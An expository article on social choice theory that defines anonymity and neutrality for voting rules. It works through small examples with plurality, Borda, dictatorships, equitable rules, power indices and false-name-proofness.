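# Anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness in voting theory, and the reduction to counts of first choices

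## Voters, rankings and voting rules

Anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness are conditions on voting rules. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot, a neutral rule ignores the names of the alternatives, and a tops-only rule ignores everything below each voter's first choice. A rule that meets all three depends only on how many voters put each alternative first. This makes proofs about such rules much shorter, but the rules discard most of the information on the ballots.

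The conditions belong to social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach a decision from the preferences or judgments of its members. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda started the field in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black greatly expanded it in the twentieth century. Researchers in the field mostly build general models and prove theorems about them, though they also look at examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

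### Rankings, profiles and domains

The basic model has n voters and m options, which theorists call alternatives and usually label *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. An alternative can be almost anything, such as a candidate for mayor or an amount to spend on a new firehouse (Zwicker, 2016, *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*).

Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst. The ranking is strict, meaning it has no ties. With three alternatives there are six possible rankings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists in a table: *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *bca*, *cab* and *cba*, with the best alternative written first. With four alternatives there are 24, and with *m* alternatives there are *m*! (*m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1). A voter's top is the alternative they rank first.

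A profile lists every voter's full ranking, so it records who submitted which ranking. Two profiles differ if a single voter orders two alternatives differently, even at the bottom of the ranking.

The domain is the set of rankings that voters may have. The universal domain contains all m! rankings of the m alternatives, and it is the natural default because it assumes nothing about what people want. Sometimes the subject of the vote justifies a smaller domain. Suppose the alternatives are a low, a middling and a high budget for the firehouse. Someone who wants the low budget presumably prefers the middling one to the high one, and it would be odd for anyone to rank the middling budget last. That leaves four of the six rankings. Theorists call such a domain single-peaked. The alternatives lie along a line, and a voter likes them less the further they lie from the favourite on either side.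 Single-peaked domains are the best-known restriction, and *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) classifies several ways of loosening them.

### Three kinds of outcome

A voting rule assigns an outcome to every profile that the domain permits. The instruction "elect whoever has more than half of the first places" does not do this when no candidate has a majority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on voting methods, 21 voters give three candidates 8, 7 and 6 first places, so the instruction produces no winner. It becomes a voting rule only when someone specifies the outcome in such cases.

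A resolute rule always selects exactly one winner, while a set-valued rule selects a non-empty set of winners and so allows ties. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses the term "social choice function" for set-valued rules, but Chatterji and Zeng use it for resolute ones. The difference matters because a theorem about one kind can be false for the other. Adding a tie-breaking method makes a set-valued rule resolute, for instance by electing the tied alternative that comes first alphabetically.

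Some rules, usually called social decision schemes, return a lottery that gives each alternative a probability, and the winner is then drawn at random. Lederer (2025) studies these rules in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. His standard example is the uniform random dictatorship, which draws one voter, each with equal probability, and elects that voter's top. The result is random unless all voters have the same top.

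### Five voters and three alternatives

Here is a profile small enough to work through by hand.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 4 and 5 | *b* | *c* | *a* |

Plurality, the most widely used rule in real elections, elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. The rest of each voter's ranking does not affect the result.

Borda's rule uses each voter's whole ranking. With m alternatives, a voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second and so on down to 0 for their last. The alternative with the highest total wins. With three alternatives, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

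A dictatorship always elects the first choice of one voter, who is fixed in advance. Grossi treats it as a useful benchmark because it satisfies some attractive conditions but is plainly unacceptable.

Majority between two fixed alternatives is a less familiar rule. It fixes two alternatives before the vote, say *a* and *b*, and elects the one that more voters rank above the other. No other alternative can win, whatever the ballots contain.

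| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places: *a* 3, *b* 2, *c* 0 | *a* |
| Borda | points: *a* 6, *b* 7, *c* 2 | *b* |
| Dictatorship of voter 1 | top of voter 1 | *a* |
| Dictatorship of voter 5 | top of voter 5 | *b* |
| Majority between *a* and *b* | 3 voters to 2 | *a* |
| Majority between *b* and *c* | 5 voters to 0 | *b* |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 3 tops out of 5, 2 out of 5 | *a* with probability 3/5, *b* with probability 2/5 |

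Plurality and Borda pick different winners because of *c*. An alternative's Borda score equals the total number of votes it would receive in separate two-way contests against each of the others. Alternative *a* gets 3 votes against *b* and 3 against *c*, for a total of 6. Alternative *b* gets only 2 against *a* but all 5 against *c*, for a total of 7. So *b* wins under Borda because of the size of its win over *c*, which no voter ranks first. Plurality counts only first choices, so it ignores this information. Whether the information should count has been disputed since Borda and Condorcet, and the question is still open.

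### Conditions on rules

A voting rule satisfies **unanimity** if an alternative wins whenever every voter ranks it first. Plurality, Borda and all dictatorships satisfy unanimity. Majority between *a* and *b* does not, because it elects *a* or *b* even if all five voters rank *c* first.

**Pareto efficiency.** One alternative Pareto-dominates another if every voter ranks it higher, and a Pareto-efficient rule never elects a dominated alternative. In the example, all five voters rank *b* above *c*, so a Pareto-efficient rule cannot elect *c*. Pareto efficiency implies unanimity, because an alternative that every voter ranks first dominates all the others. The converse is false. A rule that elects the shared first choice when there is one, and *c* otherwise, satisfies unanimity but elects *c* in the example.

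A voting rule is **strategy-proof** if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by reporting a false ranking instead of their true one while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

Borda's rule with alphabetical tie-breaking fails this test at the example profile. Voter 1's true ranking is *abc*, but *b* is about to beat *a* by 7 points to 6. If voter 1 reports *acb* instead, one point moves from *b* to *c*. Now *a* and *b* are tied at 6, *c* has 3, and the tie-break elects *a*, so voter 1 gains by burying *b*. Majority between *a* and *b* is immune to this when the number of voters is odd, because a false ranking can only move a vote from the alternative the voter prefers to the other one.

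Lederer gives several reasons to care about manipulation, including fairness. A rule that rewards manipulation favours voters who can find out how the others will vote and work out the best response, and people do not have equal means to do either.

A rule that returns lotteries is usually called strategy-proof if, for any assignment of utilities that fits a voter's true ranking, the voter cannot raise their expected utility by reporting a false one. For set-valued rules, the definition must also specify when a voter prefers one set of tied winners to another.

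A **Condorcet winner** is an alternative that beats every other alternative in pairwise majority comparisons. In the example, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 3 to 2, so *a* is the Condorcet winner, but Borda's rule does not elect it.

There is a quick way to see that *a* had to be the Condorcet winner. An alternative that more than half of the voters put first beats every rival, and Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021), in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, wrote out a proof of this that a computer can check line by line. Let *x* be the alternative with the majority of tops and *z* any rival. Everyone who ranks *z* above *x* is someone who does not put *x* first, and everyone who puts *x* first ranks *x* above *z*. Hence

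(voters with *z* above *x*) ≤ (voters without *x* on top) < (voters with *x* on top) ≤ (voters with *x* above *z*).

For *x* = *a* and *z* = *b* the four numbers are 2, 2, 3 and 3.

When no candidate has a majority of first places, first-place totals can be a poor guide to which candidate a majority prefers in pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example of 21 voters with first-place totals of 8, 7 and 6, suppose one voter ranks the candidates *abc*, seven *acb*, seven *bca* and six *cba*. Plurality elects *a*, which loses to each of the other two by 13 votes to 8. The Condorcet winner is *c*, which has the fewest first places.

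A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If three voters have the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by 2 votes to 1. Condorcet found this cycle in 1785.

### Axioms and the number of profiles

Theorists call conditions like these axioms. Unlike in geometry, an axiom in voting theory is a property that a rule may have or lack. Grossi says explicitly that none of these axioms is beyond question. Theorists hope to find a set of defensible axioms that only one rule satisfies, or to prove that no rule can satisfy them all.

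An axiom is a property of a rule, so one election is rarely enough to confirm that the rule satisfies it. At the five-voter profile, plurality, the dictatorship of voter 1 and majority between *a* and *b* all elect *a*. Someone who sees only the ballots and the winner cannot tell which of these three very different rules was used. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish the demand that the outcome be Pareto-optimal, which concerns one profile and its outcome, from the demand that the rule be Pareto-efficient, which also concerns what the rule would have done at every other profile.

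The older literature distinguishes between intraprofile and interprofile axioms. An intraprofile axiom, such as unanimity or Pareto efficiency, restricts the outcome at each profile separately, so it can be checked one profile at a time. An interprofile axiom links the outcomes at different profiles. It has the form "if profiles P and Q differ in this way, then their outcomes must be related in that way". Strategy-proofness, anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness all have this form. Interprofile axioms save much work in proofs, because the outcome at P, once known, also determines or narrows down the outcome at Q.

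Proofs need that reduction because the number of profiles, (m!)ⁿ for n voters and m alternatives, grows quickly. Three voters and three alternatives give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and the five-voter example is one of 7,776. Even ten voters and four alternatives give 24¹⁰ profiles, or about 6.3 × 10¹³. A computer that checked a million profiles every second would need about two years to check them all.

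The number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of profiles, because a rule makes a separate choice at each profile. A resolute rule for three voters and three alternatives picks one of 3 winners at each of 216 profiles, so there are 3²¹⁶ such rules, roughly 10¹⁰³. Grossi gives the corresponding formula for set-valued rules, which pick one of 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets of winners at each profile. For three voters and three alternatives, that makes 7²¹⁶ rules, more than 10¹⁸². Even with three voters and two alternatives, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 set-valued rules, too many to inspect one by one.

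Many profiles differ only slightly from one another. If voters 3 and 4 in the example exchange ballots, the profile changes, but three voters still rank the alternatives *abc* and two still rank them *bca*. Plurality and Borda return the same winners, while the winner under the dictatorship of voter 3 changes from *a* to *b*. If voter 1 instead moves *c* above *b*, every voter keeps the same top and plurality still elects *a*, but the Borda scores of *a* and *b* become equal. A proof about all voting rules has to distinguish such profiles, but a proof about a smaller class of rules may be able to treat them as one case. How much work that saves depends on which differences between profiles the proof may ignore.

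## Anonymity: ignoring who cast which ballot

A voting rule is anonymous if exchanging ballots between voters never changes the outcome. To put this formally, write a profile as *P* = (*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ), where *P*ᵢ is the ranking of voter *i*. A permutation π of the voters hands the ballots round: in the profile π*P*, voter π(*i*) casts the ballot that voter *i* cast in *P*. A rule *f* is anonymous if

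*f*(*P*) = *f*(π*P*) for every profile *P* and every permutation π.

Checking exchanges between two voters is enough, because any permutation is a series of such exchanges.

A voting rule is anonymous if its result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot, whether or not the ballots are secret. An assembly that votes by a public show of hands uses an anonymous rule if the chair only counts the hands. A company's secret ballot is not anonymous if some voters' ballots count for more than others'.

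### From profiles to tallies

The tally of a profile lists how many voters hold each of the *m*! rankings. A rule is anonymous exactly when its outcome depends only on the tally, and this equivalent form of the definition is more useful in proofs.

A rule that depends only on the tally is anonymous, because exchanging ballots leaves the tally unchanged. Conversely, every anonymous rule depends only on the tally. Suppose *f* is anonymous and the profiles *P* and *Q* have the same tally. Each ranking has as many holders in *P* as in *Q*, so we can pair the voters in *P* one-to-one with voters in *Q* who hold the same ranking. This pairing is a permutation of the voters that turns *P* into *Q*, so *f*(*P*) = *f*(*Q*) by anonymity. For instance, the profiles (*abc*, *abc*, *bca*) and (*bca*, *abc*, *abc*) both have two voters with *abc* and one with *bca*, and exchanging the ballots of voters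 1 and 3 turns one into the other.

Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, take the same step for elections in which each voter names one alternative or abstains. They write each vote as a column with a 1 in the row of the chosen alternative and zeros elsewhere, and an abstention as a column of zeros. The columns add up to the vote totals, and anonymity means that the outcome depends only on those totals. With full rankings the tally is longer, because it has an entry for each possible ranking instead of each alternative.

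The number of tallies is the number of ways to distribute *n* identical ballots among *m*! rankings, which is the binomial coefficient C(*n* + *m*! − 1, *n*).

| Voters | Alternatives | Profiles | Tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 56 |
| 5 | 3 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 10 | 4 | about 6.3 × 10¹³ | 92,561,040 |

With ten voters and four alternatives, a computer that would need two years to go through every profile could go through every tally in about a minute and a half.

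### Which rules pass

Plurality is anonymous because it uses only the number of first places each alternative receives. Borda's rule is anonymous because a ranking contributes the same points whoever submits it. Majority rule between two fixed alternatives is also anonymous. Alphabetical tie-breaking preserves anonymity, but a chair's casting vote does not, because exchanging the chair's ballot with someone else's can change which of the tied alternatives wins.

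A dictatorship violates anonymity whenever there are at least two voters, because the outcome can change if the dictator swaps ballots with a voter who has a different first choice. The uniform random dictatorship is anonymous because it selects each voter with the same probability.

Weighted voting usually violates anonymity. In the five-voter example, voters 1, 2 and 3 put *a* first and voters 4 and 5 put *b* first. If voter 5 has three votes and everyone else has one, *b* wins by 4 to 3. If voters 3 and 5 then exchange ballots, *a* wins by 5 to 2, although the number of voters casting each ballot is unchanged.

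A rule with unequal weights can still be anonymous. Suppose three voters have 2, 2 and 1 votes, and an alternative needs 3 of the 5 votes to beat its only rival. Any two voters have at least 3 votes between them and no single voter does, so this is simple majority rule, which is anonymous. The axiom concerns outcomes, and the weights written into a constitution can be a poor guide to those.

According to Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, theorists widely regard anonymity as "uncontroversial", though anonymity and neutrality together can rule out a single winner, even with two voters and two alternatives. Anonymity is also a demanding form of equality, and several weaker forms exist.

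### Equal roles without equal tallies

A believer in equality would ask at least that there be no dictator, but a rule without a dictator can still give some voters more power than others. Suppose four voters choose between *a* and *b*. Voter 1 has two votes, the others have one each, and three votes win. There is no dictator, because voters 2, 3 and 4 can together defeat voter 1. But *a* wins if its supporters are voters 1 and 2, and loses if they are voters 2 and 3.

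*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) proposes a condition between this and anonymity. A symmetry of a rule is a permutation of the voters that leaves the outcome unchanged at every profile. An anonymous rule has every permutation as a symmetry, while an equitable rule only needs, for any two voters *v* and *w*, some symmetry that carries *v* to *w*.

Their main example has nine voters in three counties, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Each county chooses between *a* and *b* by majority, and the majority of the three counties decides. Exchanging voters 1 and 2 never changes the result, since they are in the same county. Exchanging only voters 1 and 4 can change it, but exchanging their whole counties cannot, and that exchange also puts voter 1 in voter 4's place. The rule is therefore equitable, but two profiles show that it is not anonymous.

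| Supporters of *a* | County 1 | County 2 | County 3 | Votes for *a* and *b* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | *a* (3–0) | *a* (2–1) | *b* (0–3) | 5–4 | *a* |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | *a* (3–0) | *b* (1–2) | *b* (1–2) | 5–4 | *b* |

The only change is that voters 5 and 9 have exchanged ballots. Of the 362,880 permutations of nine voters, 1,296 (one in 280) are symmetries of this rule.

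Kenneth May, whose 1952 theorem on majority rule uses anonymity, remarked that "equality" was the more usual label for the condition. Bartholdi and colleagues separate anonymity from equity by distinguishing voters from the roles that a rule contains, such as "chair" or "second member of county 3". Under an anonymous rule, it makes no difference which voter has which role. Under an equitable rule, no role is better than another before people know how the others will vote, but it can still matter who has which role. If an equitable rule groups voters into counties, for example, voter 1 has no reason to prefer one county to another as such, but does have reason to care who else is in it. A hiring committee whose chair decides alone, unless indifferent, is not equitable, because the chair's role is better than the others.

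France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use variants of the county rule. But a rule that gives voters equal roles can still let a very small group decide the outcome. Suppose 10,000 voters are arranged in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. If all the voters in some row and some column agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority's choice wins. Every voter belongs to one row and one column, so the rule is equitable, yet 199 voters can decide the outcome, whereas majority rule would require 5,001. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that a winning group under an equitable rule must contain at least √*n* voters, which is 100 in this example.

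### Equal power

Another approach compares voters' influence. Two standard indices measure this influence for votes between two alternatives. A set of voters is a winning coalition if, whenever all its members vote for the same alternative, that alternative wins.

- The **Shapley–Shubik index** of a voter is a probability over random orderings. The voters join a coalition one at a time, with every order equally likely, and the index is the chance that this voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.
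- The **Banzhaf index** is a probability over random sets. Draw a set of the other voters, with every set equally likely, and the index is the chance that adding this voter turns it from losing to winning.

In the four-voter rule that gives voter 1 two votes, voter 1 decides the outcome in a random ordering when arriving second or third. Their Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 1/2, and each of the others has 1/6. For the Banzhaf index, voter 1's support changes the outcome for six of the eight sets of the other three voters, all except the empty set and the full one, which gives 6/8 = 3/4. Each of the others scores 1/4.

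Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, ask for which numbers of voters *n* a resolute rule can give every voter the same index. They consider only rules that treat the two alternatives alike and under which extra votes never hurt an alternative. Majority rule does this when *n* is odd. When *n* is even, the vote can tie, and the rule must then pick a winner based on who voted for which alternative.

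An example with six voters shows how this can be fair. An alternative with four or more votes wins. At 3–3, *a* wins if its supporters form one of the ten sets 123, 124, 135, 146, 156, 236, 245, 256, 345 and 346, and *b* wins otherwise. The list contains exactly one of the two groups in every 3–3 split, so the rule favours neither alternative. Each voter appears in five of the ten sets, and all six have equal power on both indices. The rule is still not anonymous. If only voters 1, 2 and 3 support *a*, then *a* wins, but if voters 1 and 4 exchange ballots, *b* wins.

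The same construction breaks down with four voters. There are six pairs, and the list must contain one from each of the three ways to split the voters two against two. Three pairs have six places between them, which four voters cannot share equally. For the Shapley–Shubik index no cleverer construction helps. Let *w*ₖ be the number of winning coalitions of size *k* that contain a given voter. If all four voters had the same index, 1/4, the formula for the index would reduce to

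2(3*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + 3*w*₄) = 15,

with an even number on the left and an odd one on the right. Dhar and colleagues show that this parity problem arises whenever *n* is 2, 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2, and that a rule with equal Shapley–Shubik indices exists for every other *n*.

Equal Banzhaf indices are possible for any number of voters *n* except 2, 4 and 8. The index gives winning coalitions of every size the same weight, so a voter who belongs to fewer coalitions of one size can make up for it by belonging to more of another. With 16 or more voters, this is enough to make the indices equal.

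Every equitable rule of the kind that Dhar and colleagues study gives voters equal power on both indices, but they also construct a nine-voter rule that gives equal power and is not equitable. None of these conditions can replace anonymity in a proof that works with totals. Under the county rule, knowing that *a* has five of nine votes is not enough to determine the winner. The rule's symmetries do allow some cases to be merged. Grouping its 512 profiles by how many votes *a* receives in each county, ignoring the order of the counties, gives 20 groups, whereas anonymity would give 10. The greater difficulty is that equitable rules differ in their symmetries, so a proof about all of them cannot merge the same profiles for every rule.

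### Voters with several names

So far the reason for requiring anonymity has been fairness. Anonymity can also follow from a concern about fraud, in settings such as online polls where nobody can check who cast a ballot. The voting rule must then specify an outcome for every possible group of participants. It is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under extra identities.

Bu (2013) proved in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness* that false-name-proofness implies anonymity when preferences are strict. False-name-proofness also implies strategy-proofness and population monotonicity, which means that newcomers never make an existing voter better off.

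The link to anonymity is easy to see if people may also drop their own name and vote under another. Suppose a voter called 1 could cast the same ballot under the unused name 6. The switch must not benefit them, and the reverse switch must not benefit a voter called 6 with the same ranking. Each outcome is therefore at least as good as the other under the same strict ranking, so the outcomes are identical. Moving all the voters to unused names and then back in a different order can produce any permutation of the names, so no permutation changes the outcome.

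Whether false-name-proofness forces anonymity depends on its exact definition. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) defines a strong version in which a voter casts their true ballot and may add any others. This version does not force anonymity on its own. For example, a rule could elect voter 1's top if voter 1 is the only participant, and a fixed alternative *x* in every other case. No voter gains by adding ballots, because voter 1 alone already gets their favourite and the outcome in every other case stays *x*. But the rule is not anonymous, because it treats voter 1 alone differently from voter 2 alone.

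Bonifacio and Fioravanti mainly study a weaker requirement, that nobody gains by adding copies of their own ballot. They show that it implies anonymity when combined with participation, which says that nobody gains by not voting. In the proof, a newcomer submits the same ranking as a voter *i*. By the first requirement, *i* likes the outcome without the copy at least as much as the outcome with it. By participation, the newcomer likes the outcome with the copy at least as much as the outcome without it. Their shared ranking is strict, so the two outcomes must be the same. One can therefore add a copy of *i*'s ballot under a new name and then delete the original, which transfers the ballot to the new name without affecting the result.

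Neither condition is enough on its own. A rule that elects voter 1's top choice when voter 1 takes part, and *x* otherwise, satisfies participation but gives others a reason to vote in voter 1's name. A rule that elects voter 1's last choice when voter 1 takes part, and *x* otherwise, removes that incentive, but voter 1 may do better by staying home.

This way of arriving at anonymity excludes plurality and ordinary majority rule. If copies of a ballot never change the outcome, one can delete them until a single ballot of each kind remains. The outcome then depends only on which rankings occur, so a million voters with the ranking *abc* count for no more than one. One rule that is not excluded elects *b* if every voter ranks *b* above *a*, and *a* otherwise. This rule favours *a*, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no neutral resolute rule meets both of their conditions when voters may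 have any ranking.

They find the same pattern when a group chooses a set of objects, such as which of several candidates to hire. If voters may rank the possible sets in any way, no tops-only rule can meet both conditions, treat the objects alike and leave every set possible. Such rules exist if each voter regards every object as either good or bad, whatever else the group chooses. These rules select either every object that at least one voter wants or only the objects that all voters want.

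Allowing lotteries helps only a little. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* considers neutral rules that satisfy participation and deter extra ballots of any kind. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random, elects the one that all voters prefer if they agree, and tosses a coin if they do not. In the five-voter example, where three voters have *abc* and two have *bca*, the voters agree only that *b* is better than *c*. Even if the rule always compares two alternatives, *b* wins with probability 1/2, *c* with 1/6 and *a* with 1/3, which is the chance *a* would have in a purely random draw, although a majority ranks it first.

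Fear of false names therefore supports much more than anonymity, and few election organisers would accept everything it supports. Where officials can check identities, the case for anonymity has to rest on fairness.

### When voters should count differently

That case has limits. A panel of experts may have good reason to give more weight to the member who knows most about the question. Shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares, since those with more shares have more money at stake. A federation may give its members different weights because they represent populations of different sizes.

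Goodin and List accept such exceptions. They defend anonymity for regular electoral decisions, where there is no "normatively admissible asymmetry" between voters, and mention some expert panels as a case where the condition may have to be relaxed. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the axiom depend on a prior judgment about which differences between voters are admissible, which voting theory does not supply.

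Some of the exceptions depend on who counts as a voter. A company's voting rule is not anonymous if the voters are shareholders, but it is anonymous if the voters are shares, because swapping the votes attached to two shares does not change the outcome. All the results about anonymous rules then apply, with shares as the voters.

Federations are a harder case because their states differ in population. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each representative's vote by the square root of the population represented, so a state of nine million people would have three times the weight of a state of one million. He argued that this gives individual citizens equal voting power when each state decides by majority. Bartholdi and colleagues note that others have since proposed such weights for the Council of the European Union and a parliamentary assembly of the United Nations.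 The rule is then not anonymous among the representatives, but it is meant to treat citizens equally. It is not anonymous among the citizens either, because the result depends on where each side's supporters live, as in the nine-voter example. Whoever draws the boundaries can exploit this, which would be impossible under an anonymous rule for the whole electorate.

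## Neutrality: ignoring the names of the alternatives

A voting rule is neutral if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Let σ be a permutation of the alternatives, and write σ*P* for the profile in which every ballot has σ(*x*) wherever it had *x* in *P*. A rule *f* is neutral if

*f*(σ*P*) = σ(*f*(*P*)) for every profile *P* and every permutation σ.

For a set-valued rule, σ(*f*(*P*)) is the set of renamed winners. As with anonymity, checking swaps of two alternatives is enough. The definition requires that voters can cast the renamed ballots, which they may be unable to do when the domain is restricted.

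Anonymity has the simpler formula *f*(π*P*) = *f*(*P*), because the outcome does not change when voters exchange ballots. Under neutrality, renaming the alternatives renames the outcome in the same way. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) defines both conditions for rules that return lotteries. One such rule, the uniform random dictatorship, elects *a* with probability 3/5 and *b* with probability 2/5 in the five-voter example. These probabilities stay the same however the voters exchange ballots. If *a* and *b* swap names on every ballot, *b* has probability 3/5 and *a* has 2/5.

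### A renaming by hand

Take the five-voter profile again and rename *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

| | Original profile | Renamed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1, 2 and 3 | *abc* | *bca* |
| Voters 4 and 5 | *bca* | *cab* |
| First places | *a* 3, *b* 2, *c* 0 | *b* 3, *c* 2, *a* 0 |
| Plurality winner | *a* | *b* |
| Borda scores | *a* 6, *b* 7, *c* 2 | *b* 6, *c* 7, *a* 2 |
| Borda winner | *b* | *c* |

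Under both rules the new winner is the old winner's new name. The same is true under the dictatorship of voter 1, since voter 1's top changes from *a* to *b*. Neutrality concerns only the alternatives, so a neutral rule can still be grossly unfair to voters. Conversely, a rule that always elects *a* is anonymous but not neutral.

When the alternatives are renamed, a neutral rule renames the winner in the same way, so the winner keeps its name only if the permutation leaves that name alone. A common mistake is to infer that the original and renamed profiles must have the same winner because a neutral rule ignores names. Here that would make *a* the plurality winner of the renamed profile, in which nobody ranks it first. The mistaken condition, *f*(σ*P*) = *f*(*P*), also contradicts unanimity. If all five voters have *abc*, then *a* must win, and if *a* and *b* swap names, *b* must win. A rule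 that satisfied both the mistaken condition and the real one would have to declare all the alternatives tied at every profile, because no smaller set of winners is unchanged by every renaming. Swapping *b* and *c* in the original profile, by contrast, leaves *a* the plurality winner because *a* keeps its name.

Zwicker warns that neutrality is "not an invariance property" and that the analogy with anonymity is imperfect. An anonymous rule can work from the tally alone, without the voters' names, but a neutral rule still needs the alternatives' names on the ballots to identify the winner.

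Neutrality also helps in proofs because the outcome at one profile determines the outcome at every renaming of it. With three voters and three alternatives, the 216 profiles fall into 36 groups of six renamings, and each group contains exactly one profile in which voter 1 has the ranking *abc*. A neutral resolute rule may choose any winner at those 36 profiles, and the other 180 outcomes then follow. There are therefore 3³⁶ neutral resolute rules, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, out of roughly 10¹⁰³ resolute rules. For *n* voters and *m* alternatives, Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, give the number of neutral resolute rules as *m* raised to the power (*m*!)ⁿ⁻¹.

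### Defaults, tie-breaks and agendas

One profile and one permutation are enough to show that a rule is not neutral.

| Rule | Ballots | Winner | Names to swap | Winner if neutral | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New spending needs 60 of 100 votes | 55 yes, 45 no | no | yes and no | yes | no |
| Plurality, ties broken alphabetically | *abc*, *bac* | *a* | *a* and *b* | *b* | *a* |
| Majority votes in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | *abc*, *bca*, *cab* | *c* | *b* and *c* | *b* | *c* |

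**Supermajority rules.** Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the example of a three-fifths requirement for new spending. With 55 votes for the spending and 45 against, it fails, and it fails again when the votes are swapped. The swap reveals the bias only if the number of yes votes is between 41 and 59. When the vote is 70 to 30, the larger side wins whether it is for or against the spending.

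A high threshold does not violate neutrality by itself. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, classify two-thirds majority rule as neutral, because on their definition neither alternative beats the other without two-thirds of the votes. A symmetric three-fifths rule would likewise return a tie at 55 to 45. The violation comes from making "no" the default, and the political scientist Adam Przeworski accordingly writes that the relation between supermajority rule and the status quo is "not a logical one". In practice, a supermajority rule is hard to separate from an advantage for the status quo, because the existing law stays in force if nothing happens after a tie.

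Breaking ties alphabetically is arbitrary, but some real tie-breaking rules also favour particular alternatives. Under the French electoral code, the older candidate wins a tie. If the names of the two tied candidates are swapped on every ballot, the older one still wins. Zwicker notes that parties therefore favour older candidates in some elections.

Breaking ties by voter 1's ranking is not anonymous, but it is neutral, because renaming the alternatives changes their names on every ballot, including voter 1's. *The River Method* (2025), which studies a rule based on the margins of pairwise majorities, points out that every deterministic tie-breaker violates anonymity or neutrality.

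The third example is a fixed agenda in which *a* first faces *b* in a majority vote, and the winner faces *c*. With the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, *a* beats *b* and then loses to *c*. Swapping *b* and *c* on every ballot gives *acb*, *cba* and *bac*. Now *b* beats *a* and then loses to *c*, so *c* wins again, although neutrality requires *b* to win.

Swapping *a* and *b* would not have revealed the violation, since *c* wins before and after that swap, as neutrality requires. A Condorcet winner wins wherever it stands in the agenda, so with an odd number of voters the violation can appear only in a profile without one. Zwicker considers the lack of neutrality a reason not to elect a mayor this way. But constitutions often restrict legislatures to yes-or-no majority votes, which leaves them few other ways to choose between several versions of a bill. Whoever sets the order of the amendments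 can then strongly influence the result.

### A stronger sense of the word

In work on Arrow's impossibility theorem, where rules rank all the alternatives for society instead of choosing a winner, "neutrality" often means something more demanding. If the voters who rank *a* above *b* in one profile are exactly those who rank *c* above *d* in another, society must rank *a* against *b* in the first profile as it ranks *c* against *d* in the second. Geanakoplos (2005) writes in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, "All binary social rankings are made the same way." We can call this pairwise neutrality.

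Pairwise neutrality implies Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the social ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Independence is the special case in which the neutrality condition is applied to the same pair in two profiles. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, describe this form of neutrality as stronger than independence.

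On the universal domain, pairwise neutrality is equivalent to ordinary neutrality and independence together. It implies ordinary neutrality because each renamed pair has the same pattern of support as the original pair. For the other direction, suppose the same voters favour *a* over *b* in *P* and *c* over *d* in *Q*. Renaming the alternatives in *P* so that *a* becomes *c* and *b* becomes *d* gives a profile in which, by ordinary neutrality, society ranks *c* against *d* as it ranked *a* against *b* in *P*. Every voter ranks *c* and *d* in this profile as in *Q*, so independence gives the same social ranking in *Q*.

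Borda's rule is neutral only in the ordinary sense. In the five-voter profile, voters 1, 2 and 3 rank *a* above both *b* and *c*, while voters 4 and 5 rank *a* below both, so *a* has the same supporters against *b* as against *c*. Yet *b* outscores *a* by 7 to 6, while *a* outscores *c* by 6 to 2.

Dasgupta and Maskin show how far other alternatives can affect Borda's rule. In their example, 47 voters have the ranking *xyzw*, 49 have *yzxw* and 4 have *wxyz*. With all four candidates standing, *y* beats *x* by 245 points to 198. If *z* withdraws, *x* beats *y* by 147 to 145, although nobody has changed their mind about *x* and *y*. (They use a version of independence that concerns removing candidates.)

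Confusing pairwise neutrality with ordinary neutrality can invalidate a proof. By Arrow's theorem, if there are at least three alternatives, any rule that satisfies pairwise neutrality and unanimity and always gives a transitive social ranking is a dictatorship. Unanimity means that society ranks *x* above *y* if every voter does. Borda's rule satisfies ordinary neutrality and unanimity and always gives a transitive ranking, but it is not a dictatorship.

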